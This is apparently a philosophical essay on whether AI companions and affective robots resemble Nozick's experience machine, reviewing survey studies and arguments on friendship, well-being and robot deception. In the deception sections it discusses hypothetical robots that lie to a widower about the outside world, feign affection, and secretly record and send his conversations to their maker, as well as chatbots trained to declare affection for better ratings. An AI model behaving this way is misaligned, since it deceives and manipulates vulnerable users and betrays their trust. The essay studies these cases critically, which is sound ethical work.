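Löhr (2019) gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and to people without philosophical training, and found that both groups answered inconsistently, the philosophers only slightly less so. Some untrained people, for example, refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it for good. So even if students give different answers to what is supposedly the same question because they are bad at thought experiments, philosophers may have little reason to trust their own judgement instead.

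Philosophers were no better than laypeople at accepting the terms of the story. According to Buscicchi, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either rejected a stipulation or imagined something the story did not contain, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son", although Nozick allows everybody else to plug in too. Weijers also lists 28 authors who have stated or implied that the machine refutes hedonism or similar theories, and philosophers who learned this from a textbook may find it hard to judge the case afresh.

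These results make it harder to dismiss the student surveys by arguing that experts know better, though they do not show that the philosophers were wrong about the machine.

Smith's more sweeping objection is that no survey can test the thought experiment, because someone filling in a form cannot feel what a person actually facing the decision would feel. Buscicchi replies that a calm respondent is likely to judge better than a frightened one. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what is good for people, but Smith's objection is much more serious if the aim is to predict whether they would use a real device.

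### Keeping hold of the real world

Nozick's machine cuts its user off from the world completely, which few actual pleasures do. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven also asked people about less drastic alternatives. About 29% accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, 53% accepted a pill that gave pleasant experiences, and 89% accepted a pill that improved their overall functioning without changing their experiences.

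These figures probably reflect, in part, how much people value contact with reality. Someone who takes the experience pill still lives among real people and sees the world as it is, though her feelings may no longer suit her circumstances, and the functioning pill would make her better at doing real things. But a pill is also more familiar than electrodes and a tank, and that alone might have raised acceptance. Buscicchi thinks the experience pill raises a different question, which is whether one's feelings should be appropriate to one's situation. The 89% for the functioning pill is even harder to interpret, because better functioning is useful on almost any theory of well-being, including hedonism.

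Weijers's surveys contain a smaller hint in the same direction. In a 2011 version of the Boris story, people in the machine still made their own decisions and faced tough situations, and just over 60% of 124 students thought Boris should connect. In the 2012 version, people in the machine only felt as if they did these things, and 55% of students thought he should connect. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

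Kelly Inglis's *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021) instead describes a future in which everyone is plugged into a device that gives pure pleasure without simulating a world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought that this would be a good future to achieve, and Inglis concluded that hedonism is false. Hedonists have some reason to question the test, because asking about the future of all humanity invites moral and religious objections that have nothing to do with how well any one person's life would go. Most people have also never felt pleasure that wasn't pleasure in something, so they may be unable to imagine what the machine offers. For the same reasons, the 5.3% isn't directly comparable with Hindriks and Douven's 29%.

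An artificial companion is closer to the pill than to the tank in at least one respect, because a widower who talks to his robot still lives in his own house and can ring his daughter. If the pattern in these surveys is real, people who would never enter Nozick's machine might readily accept a companion.

### How bad the alternative is

Acceptance also depends heavily on the alternative. In De Brigard's survey, 87% said they would stay in the machine when the alternative was prison. Weijers later found a similar effect with a much more ordinary misfortune, the loss of family and friends.

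Weijers gave 140 Americans, recruited online, a story in which they were offered a permanent place in a machine. Life there would be vastly more enjoyable than their own and free of illness, but they would meet only improved versions of their favourite people, not real ones. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. A second group of 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so they would have no further contact with them whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

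People in the second group could have made new friends outside the machine, but two thirds of them preferred simulations of their old ones. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. He leaves open whether wanting to keep existing relationships is a bias. The surveys are unpublished and the two groups contained different people, but a difference of 26 points between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

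Weijers found some evidence that unhappy people are keener on the machine, but it is weak. In the first group, those who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to accept, as were those interested in virtual reality. But he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which he himself calls "fishing", and neither trait clearly predicted the second group's answers. In both groups, once he allowed for their other answers, people who described their relationships as supportive were, if anything, more likely to plug in. So the surveys give no firm support to the idea that the people who would choose a simulated friend are mainly lonely.

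These results suggest that the same person might refuse a simulated friend while her real ones are around and accept it after losing them, so answers from students with full social lives are a poor guide to what a lonely widower would choose. Accepting the simulation would not show that it was good for the person, since the students who stayed in the machine to avoid prison may have thought it merely better than a cell.

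## Is an artificial companion like an experience machine?

Like Nozick's machine, an artificial companion can make its user feel loved although nothing loves her. In most other respects, the companion is much milder.

| | Nozick's machine | A companion such as Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user know what it is? | No, she thinks everything is really happening | Usually |
| Does she keep her memory? | She forgets having plugged in | Yes |
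| How much of her life does it cover? | Nearly all of it | Some conversations |
| Can she leave? | Briefly, every two years; never in the 1989 version | At any time |
| Do the loving words come from anything that cares? | No | No, as far as anyone can tell |

The biggest difference is probably what the user knows. Polly, the twin who spends her life in the machine in Hawkins's story, has no real relationships but believes she does. A Replika user generally knows that she is talking to software, because its makers advertise it as an AI. She therefore avoids Polly's misfortune if it is being mistaken about one's own life, but knowing the truth doesn't help if the misfortune is that nobody loves her.

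Nozick called plugging into the experience machine "a kind of suicide". That charge doesn't apply to the user of an artificial companion, because she remembers her life and goes on making decisions in it, so she is still brave or timid, kind or unkind.

Nozick's argument is also about whole lives. He had no objection to short visits, and we can't infer anything about half an hour on a phone from the judgement that a lifetime in the tank would not be best. But half an hour can be all a person has of one particular good, as when a widower's only affectionate conversation each day is with his robot.

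Being free to leave makes it easier to try a companion and recover if it was a mistake, but the company is also free to change the product. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, describe how Replika's maker, Luka, switched off the app's "erotic roleplay" feature in early 2023. One distressed user wrote that it was "like losing a best friend". Nozick stipulated that his machine never fails, so a hedonist has a reason to be wary of Replika that doesn't apply to the machine.

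A companion is also much less pleasant than a machine that supplies any experience one likes. Hedonism implies that life in Nozick's machine would be best, but not that life with Replika would be. A hedonist can therefore agree that a life with Replika is not the best life.

One similarity remains after all these differences. The affectionate words come from nothing that feels affection, in the tank or on the phone.

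### A machine with short sessions

Andreea Vlad argues in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* that Nozick made his machine too easy to refuse. The user must commit to two years before she has tried it and leave people who depend on her, and the machine looks horrible. Vlad writes that if Nozick was so sure people care about more than pleasure, he should not have minded letting them try it for a shorter time.

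In her version, people might start with an hour or two. They remember their real lives while inside, can return to them whenever they want, and can arrange longer sessions. The machine also looks more dignified than a tank with electrodes. Vlad considers this the harder test and expects many more people to accept it.

She also predicts that people would first try the machine for amusement, perhaps ironically. They would then start comparing it with the rest of their lives, which would seem less appealing because the machine gives each of them the experiences they most want. They would spend their free time in it and get someone else to take over some of their family duties. They would neglect their friends, become lonely, and return to the machine for that reason, while telling themselves that they could always stop. Vlad thinks that a reliable support system or strong values could keep someone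 out of this spiral.

She says Replika fits her model well because it is always available, remembers what people tell it and asks about it later. She concludes that at best it can show someone what it is like to feel appreciated, and at worst it leaves them isolated and dependent on a program that feels nothing for them. People's actual choices are what matter, and these may differ from what they say they would choose.

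Vlad has no data on this slide, and one step of it is less plausible for Replika than for her imagined machine. She stipulates that the machine is better than real life, but a real app can be repetitive or dull, and its user may drift back to her friends. Even if most people did slide, this would not show that they were well off. Vlad accepts this, since she thinks people often choose badly, and she borrows the phrase "consent is not enough" from the writer Louise Perry. She therefore needs to say what makes the choice bad. A desire theorist may find this particularly hard, because a woman who gradually stops wanting friends ends up with fewer unfulfilled desires, much as she would in Forrester's desire machine.

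Comforting illusions don't always lead people away from others. Vlad discusses Harry, a character invented by the philosopher Julie Kirsch, who deludes himself into thinking better of himself and becomes hard-working and sociable as a result. Vlad thinks Harry differs from Replika's users because he is growing in the real world. This seems right, but it suggests that a companion that made its user bolder with strangers would be closer to Harry's illusion than to the experience machine.

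### Being loved and feeling loved

In *Artificially Yours*, a book about friendship and chatbots, Valerie Tiberius (2026) tries to say what relationships with chatbots lack. Friends can be pleasant or useful, they can shape who we are, and the best friendships are good for their own sakes. She finds that these relationships have some of the same values, but thinks that relationships with even much more advanced systems are highly unlikely to have them all.

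Tiberius's standards for friendship are not especially strict. According to *Artificially yours…*, Charles Barbour's review of the book in Open Forum, she thinks Aristotle asked too much when he held that we should love friends purely for who they are. People also call their friends when they are depressed or need help moving house, and she thinks this is part of what makes friendship valuable. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she says that chatbots can be fun, give helpful advice, and help some people get better at talking with their human friends.

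Chatbots cannot care about their users, at least for now. Tiberius defines an ideal friendship as one in which two people are close, enjoy doing things together, and care about each other for the other's sake. According to the Kirkus review of *Artificially Yours*, she also thinks that chatbots can't genuinely admire us, share our vulnerability or understand human mortality. They also lack what she calls friction. Friends are often difficult, which gives people practice in tolerance and compassion, whereas companies design chatbots to be compliant.

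Barbour calls the difference "between being loved and feeling loved" the book's central distinction. A father whose daughter loves him but never shows it doesn't feel her love, and a Replika user may feel loved without being loved. An experientialist has to say that the daughter's love does the father no good until it affects his experience.

In *It's Good to Be Loved*, Tiberius argues that experientialism is harder to reject than philosophers have assumed, and that recent developments in AI make this old debate urgent again. She also proposes a theoretically grounded way to reject the view.

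In at least one respect, it is harder to say what is wrong with relying on an artificial companion than with entering Nozick's machine. Readers who reject the machine may be objecting to the tank, the deception, the abandoned family or the lost memories. None of these objections applies to a contented Replika user who knows the facts and keeps her job. Anyone who still thinks she is missing something has to say what it is, and why lacking it is bad for her when she feels fine.

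Mutual care is the natural answer to what an artificial companion lacks, and Tiberius says that people value it for its own sake. An experientialist can agree that they value it and still ask why having it benefits them. One reply is that people enjoy feeling loved because they take the feeling as a sign that someone loves them. A woman who discovered that her husband had never cared for her probably wouldn't be consoled by how pleasant the feeling had been. This reply works well for people who are deceived, but less well for a Replika user who knows that the chatbot doesn't love her and enjoys the conversations anyway. A critic who says that she is also missing something has to hold that being loved is good in itself, not merely that being deceived about it is bad.

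### Can anyone be a friend to a chatbot?

Lott and Hasselberger agree that chatbots don't care about their users, but their main argument concerns the user's side of the relationship. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. To be someone's friend, a person must care about that friend's good for the friend's own sake.
2. It makes sense to care about something in this way only if it has a good of its own.
3. An AI companion has no good of its own.
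4. Therefore, it makes no sense to be a friend to an AI companion.

They explain the second and third premises by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But sand is bad for the car only because it stops the car from doing what people want. A camel's heart and lungs keep the camel alive whether or not anyone wants to ride it, so the camel has a good of its own, which the car lacks. They argue that chatbots are like cars, since people build them to serve human purposes.

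A Replika user might object that she loves the character she talks to, not the software that produces it. Lott and Hasselberger grant that the character's good differs from the software's. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that trains therapists by playing someone in despair, and note that a virus that made its character happy would break the program. But they argue that the character is a tool too. Lamentbot's makers chose the character's misery to suit therapists, just as Replika's makers chose its character's warmth to suit customers. When Luka changed Replika in 2023, users could sensibly mourn what they had lost, but in Lott and Hasselberger's view they would have been confused to worry that the chatbot itself had suffered.

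Lott and Hasselberger answer several writers who defend one-sided friendship. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets and points out that people can care about things that cannot care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes "e-friendship", a one-way affection in which a person likes a particular robot and wants to keep it from harm. Helen Ryland argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with robots. Lott and Hasselberger reply that all three neglect what it means to care about something for its own sake. They say pets are a poor comparison because a dog, unlike a robot, can flourish or suffer. They add that Ryland's own theory requires mutual goodwill, and that a robot doesn't have goodwill merely because its designers made it harmless.

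A defender could answer that people do feel affection for their chatbots. Lott and Hasselberger accept this, but compare these people to a man who says he is terrified of a water bottle while insisting it isn't dangerous. His heart may be racing, but it is hard to understand his state as fear. Caring about a friend likewise involves believing that things can go well or badly for them. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) similarly argues that people cannot empathize with agents that lack beliefs, values or interests.

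The argument is convincing about friendship in the full sense, but it establishes less about well-being. A hedonist can accept all four lines and add that a relationship can be pleasant without being a friendship. Lott and Hasselberger do mention two benefits of friendship that a companion's user misses: taking pleasure in a friend's flourishing, and facing demands for patience or self-sacrifice that might make her a better person. They also call a technological fix for loneliness "a conceptual confusion", because a tool can't be a friend. That seems too strong, since a telephone can make a lonely man less lonely by connecting him to a friend, even though it isn't one itself.

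### Three objections to growing attached to a machine

Eva Weber-Guskar (2021), in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, considers what she calls an affective relationship, which is less ambitious than love or serious friendship. A person interacts with a system over time, the system stores information about them, and they become fond of it. Her examples are healthy adults who chose the system themselves and have other people in their lives. Cheng, for instance, has friends and colleagues but lives with Azuma, a hologram that asks how he slept and messages him during the day. He misses her when she breaks down.

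Someone might object that Cheng must be deluded, because he couldn't have this relationship without believing that Azuma has emotions, and she has none. On this view, the delusion is wrong whether he or someone else caused it. Weber-Guskar replies that he may only be imagining that Azuma has feelings, as people do with characters in a novel. She admits that this comparison is imperfect. Anna Karenina can't respond to her readers, and they eventually put the book down, whereas Azuma answers Cheng every day for years. If he never stops imagining that she has feelings, this may be hard to tell apart from self-delusion.

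She has other replies. Cheng could follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and treat Azuma as having beliefs and feelings because this is the easiest way to predict what Azuma will do, without taking a view on what goes on inside her. Even if he is deluding himself, that isn't as bad as deluding someone else, and he might be better off happy with the delusion than unhappy with the truth. Hedonists will like this last reply, but people who think knowledge is good in itself don't have to accept it. It is a separate question whether the company deceives Cheng by having Azuma say she looks forward to seeing him.

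Others object that a good relationship requires both sides to feel something. Weber-Guskar answers with examples of good relationships in which the two sides don't feel the same things. Infants don't have feelings for their parents comparable to their parents' feelings for them, and a parakeet may feel nothing much for its owner. Weber-Guskar also denies that affection has to be directed at a being that feels. Cheng can't appropriately be happy because Azuma is happy, but he can be happy because she smiles or says something charming.

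The infants and parakeets in Weber-Guskar's examples have a good of their own, in Lott and Hasselberger's sense, so a parent can act for an infant's sake even if the infant gives little back. Cheng can do nothing for Azuma's sake, because Azuma has no such good. The examples therefore show that love need not be equal on both sides, but not that it can be good when there is nobody on the other side. To show that, she has to rely on her claim that people can be fond of a smile, which is true but makes the relationship sound rather thin.

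Weber-Guskar seems to recognise this, conceding that many of the things people value in one another depend on mutual feeling, empathy, morality and autonomy. People want to share emotions with someone who has had similar ones, and to have the respect of someone who can judge them. They also value that a partner could leave but chooses not to. Azuma offers company of a sort and steady attention, and Weber-Guskar concludes only that this is a different kind of relationship, which need not be a bad one.

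The last objection is that attachment to machines leads people to neglect each other. Karen, another of Weber-Guskar's characters, lives with a robot dinosaur and might one day save it from a car instead of saving a child. Weber-Guskar replies that Karen's affection may change what she wants to do, but it gives her no good reason to value the robot above the child. A subtler version of the objection is that Karen wastes her limited time and emotional energy on something that doesn't need them. Weber-Guskar thinks this may be regrettable but is not wrong, because nobody has a right to Karen's love. She adds that a relationship with a robot doesn't prevent relationships with people.

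This last point is true of her examples because she chose people who also have human relationships and excluded those who depend on the machine. Her defence is reasonable for Cheng, but it doesn't extend to a housebound man whose robot is his only company. We would need empirical evidence, which none of these arguments provides, to know how often companions displace human relationships.

### Two men who feel equally cared for

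Suppose Henry and Walter, both widowers, feel equally cared for. Henry's old friend Margaret rings him every evening. Walter talks to an artificial companion on his phone, which asks about his bad hip as warmly as Margaret asks about Henry's. Walter knows that it is software and doesn't care about him.

For a hedonist, the two men are equally well off if their lives are equally pleasant overall, and feeling cared for is only part of that. Margaret can bring soup when Henry is ill, and he can enjoy her good news. She can also die before he does and leave him grieving. A hedonist has to add up all these pleasures and pains, and could find either man better off.

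An experientialist who isn't a hedonist can consider more than pleasure. Kraut, for example, counts feelings of loving as well as feelings of being loved, so he would ask whether Walter feels any love for the companion. But if the men's experiences are alike in every way that matters, he too has to call their lives equally good. Their experiences might have to differ, though, because part of feeling cared for is thinking that somebody cares, and Walter doesn't think so. If his knowledge dulls the feeling, an experientialist can prefer Henry's life because it contains better experiences.

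On a desire theory, the answer depends on what Walter wants. If he wants somebody to care about him, he is worse off than Henry, however good the evenings feel. If he only wants a kind voice at the end of the day, he has what he wants. Desire theorists usually consider what a person would want if fully informed, but this makes less difference for Walter than for a deceived man, because Walter already knows the most important fact. They could still ask whether he stopped wanting friends only because he had given up hope of finding any.

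Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism discounts pleasures that people take in falsehoods, but it needn't discount Walter's. If he enjoys the companion's jokes and its good memory for his stories, his pleasure is in something true and counts in full. If he came to believe that the companion loved him, and he took pleasure in that, the theory would discount that pleasure.

Objective list theorists usually count friendship among the things that are good for a person. Henry has it and Walter doesn't, so Walter lacks one good thing, though he knows the truth about his situation. If he sincerely believed that the companion cared about him, he would lack that knowledge too. In either case, Walter isn't necessarily worse off than Henry overall, because the list doesn't specify how much friendship matters, and Henry might find Margaret tiresome.

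### If the machine were conscious

We have assumed so far that Walter's companion feels nothing. If it were conscious, some of these verdicts would change, but consciousness alone would not give Walter what Henry has. A conscious machine could find him boring and still produce affectionate words, as an actor can. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, he gains the missing good only if the machine also cares about him.

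According to Barbour, Tiberius thinks a machine's consciousness would be so alien that mutual care would almost certainly be impossible. People and dogs do seem to feel affection for each other despite considerable differences, but both are mammals that know hunger and fear, and a machine might have nothing comparable.

Lott and Hasselberger limit their argument to existing systems and leave open whether only living things have a good of their own. A conscious companion would be a hard case for them. Its makers would have built it for human purposes, like a car, but if it could suffer, its suffering would presumably be bad for it and not just for its customers. They already accept that a dog bred for companionship is more than a tool, so something created for a human purpose can still have a good of its own. If the capacity to suffer is enough for such a good, their third premise would be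 false of this machine, and Walter could sensibly be its friend.

Walter might still not have everything Henry has. Margaret could stop ringing, and Henry values her calls partly because she chooses to keep making them. A company could build a conscious companion that couldn't leave Walter or stop liking him, but its devotion would lack one of the things Weber-Guskar says people value in each other.

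Under hedonism, Walter himself would be no better off unless his experience changed. But a hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure would now also have to consider the machine's experience, because the evenings that comfort Walter might be miserable for the machine.

Walter probably couldn't tell from the conversation which sort of machine he had, since a chatbot that learned from human writing can produce the same kind words whether or not it feels anything. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, how well his life was going could depend on a fact he would never discover. Experientialists find this hard to believe, though their critics already accept the same conclusion about a man whose wife secretly doesn't love him.

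## When does an affective robot deceive its user, and can that be justified?

Sony promoted its robot dog, AIBO, as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". AIBO could chase a ball, respond to its name and display six "emotions", including happiness and fear, with its tail, eyes, barks and whines, but it felt none of them. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be wrong to give lonely older people machines like this as companions, because most of the comfort they brought would depend on a delusion.

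Sparrow conceded a good deal to the makers. He thought engineers would probably manage to build robot pets that brought out the same feelings as real ones. He also listed their advantages: they wouldn't bite or foul the carpet, and an owner could switch them off before going on holiday. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A robot pet has no feelings, and won't have any for the foreseeable future.
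2. People can get the main benefits of a pet from a robot only if they believe, at some level, that it has feelings for them.
3. Those benefits therefore depend on a delusion.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately, and they fail in it when a delusion leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
5. It is wrong to make or sell something if one intends or foresees that it will delude people in this way.
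6. Therefore, it is wrong to make or sell robot pets as companions for lonely people.

He judged owners more gently than makers. In his view, a man who dotes on a robot dog is foolish rather than wicked, and there is nothing wrong with giving him one as a toy, like a video game or a spinning top. It becomes wrong when the giver hopes or expects that the man will treat it as he would a real dog.

Many owners would deny the second premise, because they know AIBO is a machine and love it anyway. Sparrow answers that if they really love it as they would a dog, rather than a car, they must have mistaken beliefs they aren't aware of. That may be true of some owners, but nothing an owner said could count against it. It also isn't the only explanation, since people cry over characters in novels without secretly believing they exist.

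Sparrow compares robot pets to an experience machine for grandparents. The grandparents lie in a drab nursing home with few visitors, but the machine makes them feel that they are going to balls and skiing downhill. Sparrow expects few readers to find this acceptable, even if the grandparents know about the machine and want to stay in it. He takes that reaction to reflect a belief that illusory experiences "do not count for anything in a human life". Nozick's thought experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, since life in the machine could fall short of the best life and still be better than life in the drab room. Readers may also object because they think the relatives should have visited.

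*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) extended the argument to robots that look after older people, and gave a second reason for thinking delusion bad. The Sparrows argue that most people want real friends and real love, not merely the belief that they have them. These are desires about the world, so a pleasant illusion leaves them unfulfilled. And someone who doesn't know how things are can't do much to get what she wants. The Sparrows conclude that a robot that makes people happier by deluding them harms them.

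This is a desire theorist's argument, and it works better for some illusions than others. The lie about Sunday deprives the widower of his lunch with the neighbour, so even a hedonist can count it as harmful. If the robot only says it missed him, his wish for someone to miss him remains unfulfilled, but it was unfulfilled before the robot arrived. In that case, the robot has made him worse off only if the illusion stops him from looking for company elsewhere, or if false beliefs are bad for him in themselves.

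The Sparrows also make a Kantian objection, which doesn't depend on any theory of well-being. They say that deceiving someone for his own happiness still means treating him as an object to manipulate.

### What critics mean by deception

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that people who call emotional robots deceptive make at least three separate claims: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't. He has doubts about all three.

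Coeckelbergh says existing robots can't intend anything, because intention requires consciousness. A critic could blame the designers instead, but he thinks they usually just want people to find the robot easy to communicate with. Even when designers do mean to deceive, this isn't always wrong. Nobody objects to films in which rabbits talk, and he says most people accept that it is sometimes right to deceive very young children or people with cognitive impairments for their own good.

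This doesn't weaken Sparrow's argument much, because he blames designers for what they can foresee as well as what they intend. A company can sincerely want its robot to be easy to talk to and still know that many customers will believe the robot likes them.

Coeckelbergh suggests that critics who call a robot's emotions "unreal" may mean that they come from an artificial system and not a living body. He asks why that should matter to people who enjoy the interaction, given that most of us happily respond to characters in films and games. Critics may instead mean that the emotions don't express a true inner self. He replies that the ideal of emotional authenticity is a fairly recent Romantic one, and that Buddhist and other Eastern traditions don't assume that even people have such a self.

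Neither reply addresses the simpler complaint that the robot feels nothing. A Buddhist who denies that there is a lasting self still accepts that toothache hurts. When the robot says it is sad that the widower is going out, he may well believe that something feels sad, and no theory about the self makes that belief true.

Coeckelbergh doubts the remaining claim on more philosophical grounds. A critic who accuses a robot of pretending to be something else has to separate what it really is from how it appears. Phenomenologists such as Martin Heidegger argue that people always observe reality from a particular standpoint. On this view, a robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion in someone's living room, and neither appearance is more real than the other. Coeckelbergh adds that telling a contented owner that it's "only a machine" may be beside the point, and can be as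 paternalistic as giving old people robots without asking them.

The worry about paternalism is reasonable, though telling a man something he can ignore barely limits his freedom. The idea that both appearances are equally real is harder to accept once he relies on one of them. Suppose he falls and waits for his robot companion to notice and call for help, because he thinks it worries about him. If the robot can't detect falls, the engineer's description was right about what he needed to know.

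Despite his doubts, Coeckelbergh gives cautious practical advice. He agrees with the Sparrows that it is wrong to use robots to reduce human contact, and he recommends that designers who want people's trust avoid inviting accusations of deception. He suspects that people might eventually stop asking whether a robot's emotional responses are authentic and instead ask whether they suit the occasion. He doesn't claim to know whether that change would be good.

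### Deceiving without meaning to

Amanda and Noel Sharkey consider a robot deceptive whenever its social behaviour doesn't match its actual abilities. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) agree in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, and add that a robot can deceive unintentionally through its appearance or behaviour. Similarly, some people with dementia mistake a toy doll for a real baby, try to feed it, and even give up their own bed so that it can sleep, although the toymaker never meant to deceive them.

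Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception much more narrowly, as the intentional creation of a false belief. In their view, a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into thinking that the robot is a real human or animal. Paro can comfort someone who never mistakes it for a live seal, so they don't consider it deceptive. Emily Collins similarly argues that the makers of animal-like robots aren't trying to convince anyone that the robots are alive.

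This seems too strict, because people can be wrong about a robot without mistaking it for a human or an animal. The widower knows that the lamp-headed device on his table isn't a person, but he can still believe that it was lonely while he was out.

The disagreement is partly about words, and we could reserve "deceive" for deliberate cases and say "mislead" for the rest. It matters more who is responsible for the false belief. If training led a chatbot to declare affection because doing so got better ratings, perhaps nobody at the company intended users to believe the affection was real. But the company could have foreseen that users would believe it, and could have tested whether they did.

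If deception needs no intention, it is common, and it can't all be wrong. Conjurers and placebos would count. It therefore makes sense to judge each case by its effects on people. A user who overestimates a robot's affection might turn down an invitation because she doesn't want to leave it alone, and one who overestimates its understanding might follow its advice about her medication. If the false belief has no such effects, there may be little wrong with the deception.

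Judging by effects also avoids a problem with the Sparrows' position. Under a set of British principles for robotics, robots should not have a deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users. Prescott points out in *Robots are not just tools* that every companion robot is deceptive on the Sparrows' view, so someone could use this principle to condemn all of them, however much good they did.

But people who agree to judge deception by its effects may disagree about which effects are bad. A hedonist looks for later distress, whereas an objective list theorist counts the false belief itself as a loss. Judging by effects would also permit a flawless lie with no bad consequences, even though a Kantian objects to the lie itself.

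### What the robot is false about

The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception by what the robot misrepresents: external state, superficial state and hidden state deception (as listed in Van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2021, *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions*).

External state deception is about the world outside the robot. The widower's robot deceives him this way when it says his daughter is coming on Sunday, and again when it invents the flat tyre. These lies would be wrong for the same reasons if a person told them.

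In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have a feeling or other inner state that it lacks. For example, it might say it has been looking forward to its user's return from the shops, or lower its head when the user says goodnight. Van Maris and colleagues cite Danaher for the view that this shouldn't count as deception. Most of the dispute between Sparrow and his critics is about this kind, and it is the only kind they discuss in detail.

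Hidden state deception conceals something the robot has or can do. Suppose the widower's robot droops its head at ten o'clock as if asleep, but keeps its microphone on and sends the recordings to its maker. The robot has told him nothing false, but he thinks he is alone and might say things to his brother on the phone that he would never say in front of a stranger. This seems worse than the pretended affection, because it works against him and he gets nothing in return.

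The kinds of deception can also support each other. A man who believes his robot is fond of him has less reason to doubt what it says about Sunday, or to wonder what it does with his conversations. So a display of affection that is harmless in itself can make a later lie more effective.

The case of the photographs is harder to classify. Everything the robot says is true, but by saying it instead of answering the widower's question, the robot leaves him with a false belief about the outside world. If we judge deception by what it leads people to believe, this is external state deception too. A company rule against robots stating falsehoods would not have prevented it.

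### Experiments with an expressive robot

In a 2020 study, Van Maris and colleagues examined whether superficial state deception affects older people in practice. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed the results for 14 of them, aged 61 to 90. Each person had eight short sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.5 metres tall, which talked about the Seven Wonders of the World and asked simple questions.

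For ten participants, Pepper was expressive in half of the sessions and neutral in the other half. The other four met only the neutral Pepper. When the expressive Pepper was meant to be happy, it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements. When it was meant to be sad, it did the opposite. The robot followed a script, and a hidden experimenter prompted it to continue at the right moments.

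The ten people who met both versions rated them much the same and were no more attached to the expressive one. Compared with the four who met only the neutral robot, they found Pepper more of a social presence and agreed more strongly with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". These two differences could easily be due to chance, because the comparison group was very small, both results were only just statistically significant, and the researchers had compared the groups on many other measures without finding a difference.

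Most people's attachment was low or moderate, and it didn't grow over the four weeks. Two people scored high from the first measurement onwards. Both had met the expressive robot, but so had ten of the fourteen participants.

At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said it had, and all three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have been too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had known all along that it was a machine. One of them called it "a distraction for when you are lonely".

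These answers are mildly reassuring, since most participants seem to have understood what Pepper was. But asking people whether a robot has deceived them is a poor way to find those it has deceived most successfully, because they will say no. The questionnaires didn't solve this problem, because they measured things like social presence, which may go up whether someone holds a false belief or is enjoying a good performance.

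Van Maris and colleagues acknowledge these limits in their 2021 paper on the same study. They had also filmed the sessions and recorded people's voices, heart rates and skin responses, but learned little from any of it. Participants laughed on camera because their guesses about the length of the Great Wall were so far out, not because of Pepper's behaviour. The skin sensors had worked on the researchers' colleagues but gave unusable readings in the study. The team concluded that there seem to be no adequate tools for judging the ethical impact of long-term contact with social robots, and asked whether researchers should keep developing such robots if they can't measure the harm.

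*Ethical Considerations of (Contextually) Affective Robot Behaviour* reports a shorter experiment by Van Maris, Zook and colleagues, in which 48 students (average age 21) each had one session with Pepper. The robot told each student a cheerful or sombre story about polar bear cubs, with either matching emotional behaviour or a neutral manner. Its manner had no detectable effect on the students' mood or on their opinion of the robot. The researchers inferred that emotional deception is a smaller concern than they had expected.

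This doesn't follow. The students couldn't reliably tell the happy Pepper from the neutral one, so its happy manner can hardly have deceived them. Nor is a stable mood evidence of accurate beliefs. A more useful result is that the students rated the robot as less happy after the sombre story than after the cheerful one, so the story's content apparently influenced what emotion they saw in the robot. If so, toning down a robot's gestures won't stop people from seeing emotions in it as long as it talks about emotional things.

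The Pepper in these studies recited fixed lines about monuments and polar bears. A robot that runs a language model can ask a man about his late wife by name, remember next week that he quarrelled with his son, and tell him it has been thinking about him. The weak attachment in the retirement villages is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to such a robot after a year. It is also no guide to how they will respond to lies about the outside world, because Pepper didn't tell any.

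### Playing along with the robot

If the user sees through the illusion, perhaps nobody has deceived him. Weber-Guskar defends Cheng and his hologram partly in this way, and some evidence suggests that robot owners do see through the illusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reports on research into what AIBO owners wrote in an online chatroom. Many were very attached to their robots, but fewer than 10% of those who shared their feelings showed any sign of believing that their pet had rights or deserved blame for misbehaving. This suggests that most of them didn't treat AIBO as a moral being, but they may still have thought it was fond of them, which is the belief Sparrow worries about.

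Some people want a robot because it isn't alive. In UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), a columnist who prefers real dogs quotes online comments about a new robot dog. One commenter had lost a dog and couldn't bear to lose another. A second liked the idea of a pet that "doesn't die in a dozen years". These commenters know the robot isn't a dog, so they fit Sparrow's argument poorly, although a handful of comments can't show what they would believe after living with it.

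The Sparrows doubt that an illusion people see through can do them much good. They allow that a robot might amuse someone who knows exactly what it is, but compare this to an interesting view from the window. Real pets hold people's attention partly because they make demands that are hard to ignore. A designer can imitate this by making a robot sulk when neglected, but then the robot loses the convenience the commenters liked. If the Sparrows are right, the users who get the most comfort will tend to be those who believe the illusion. This empirical prediction is plausible, but the Sparrows offer no data for it.

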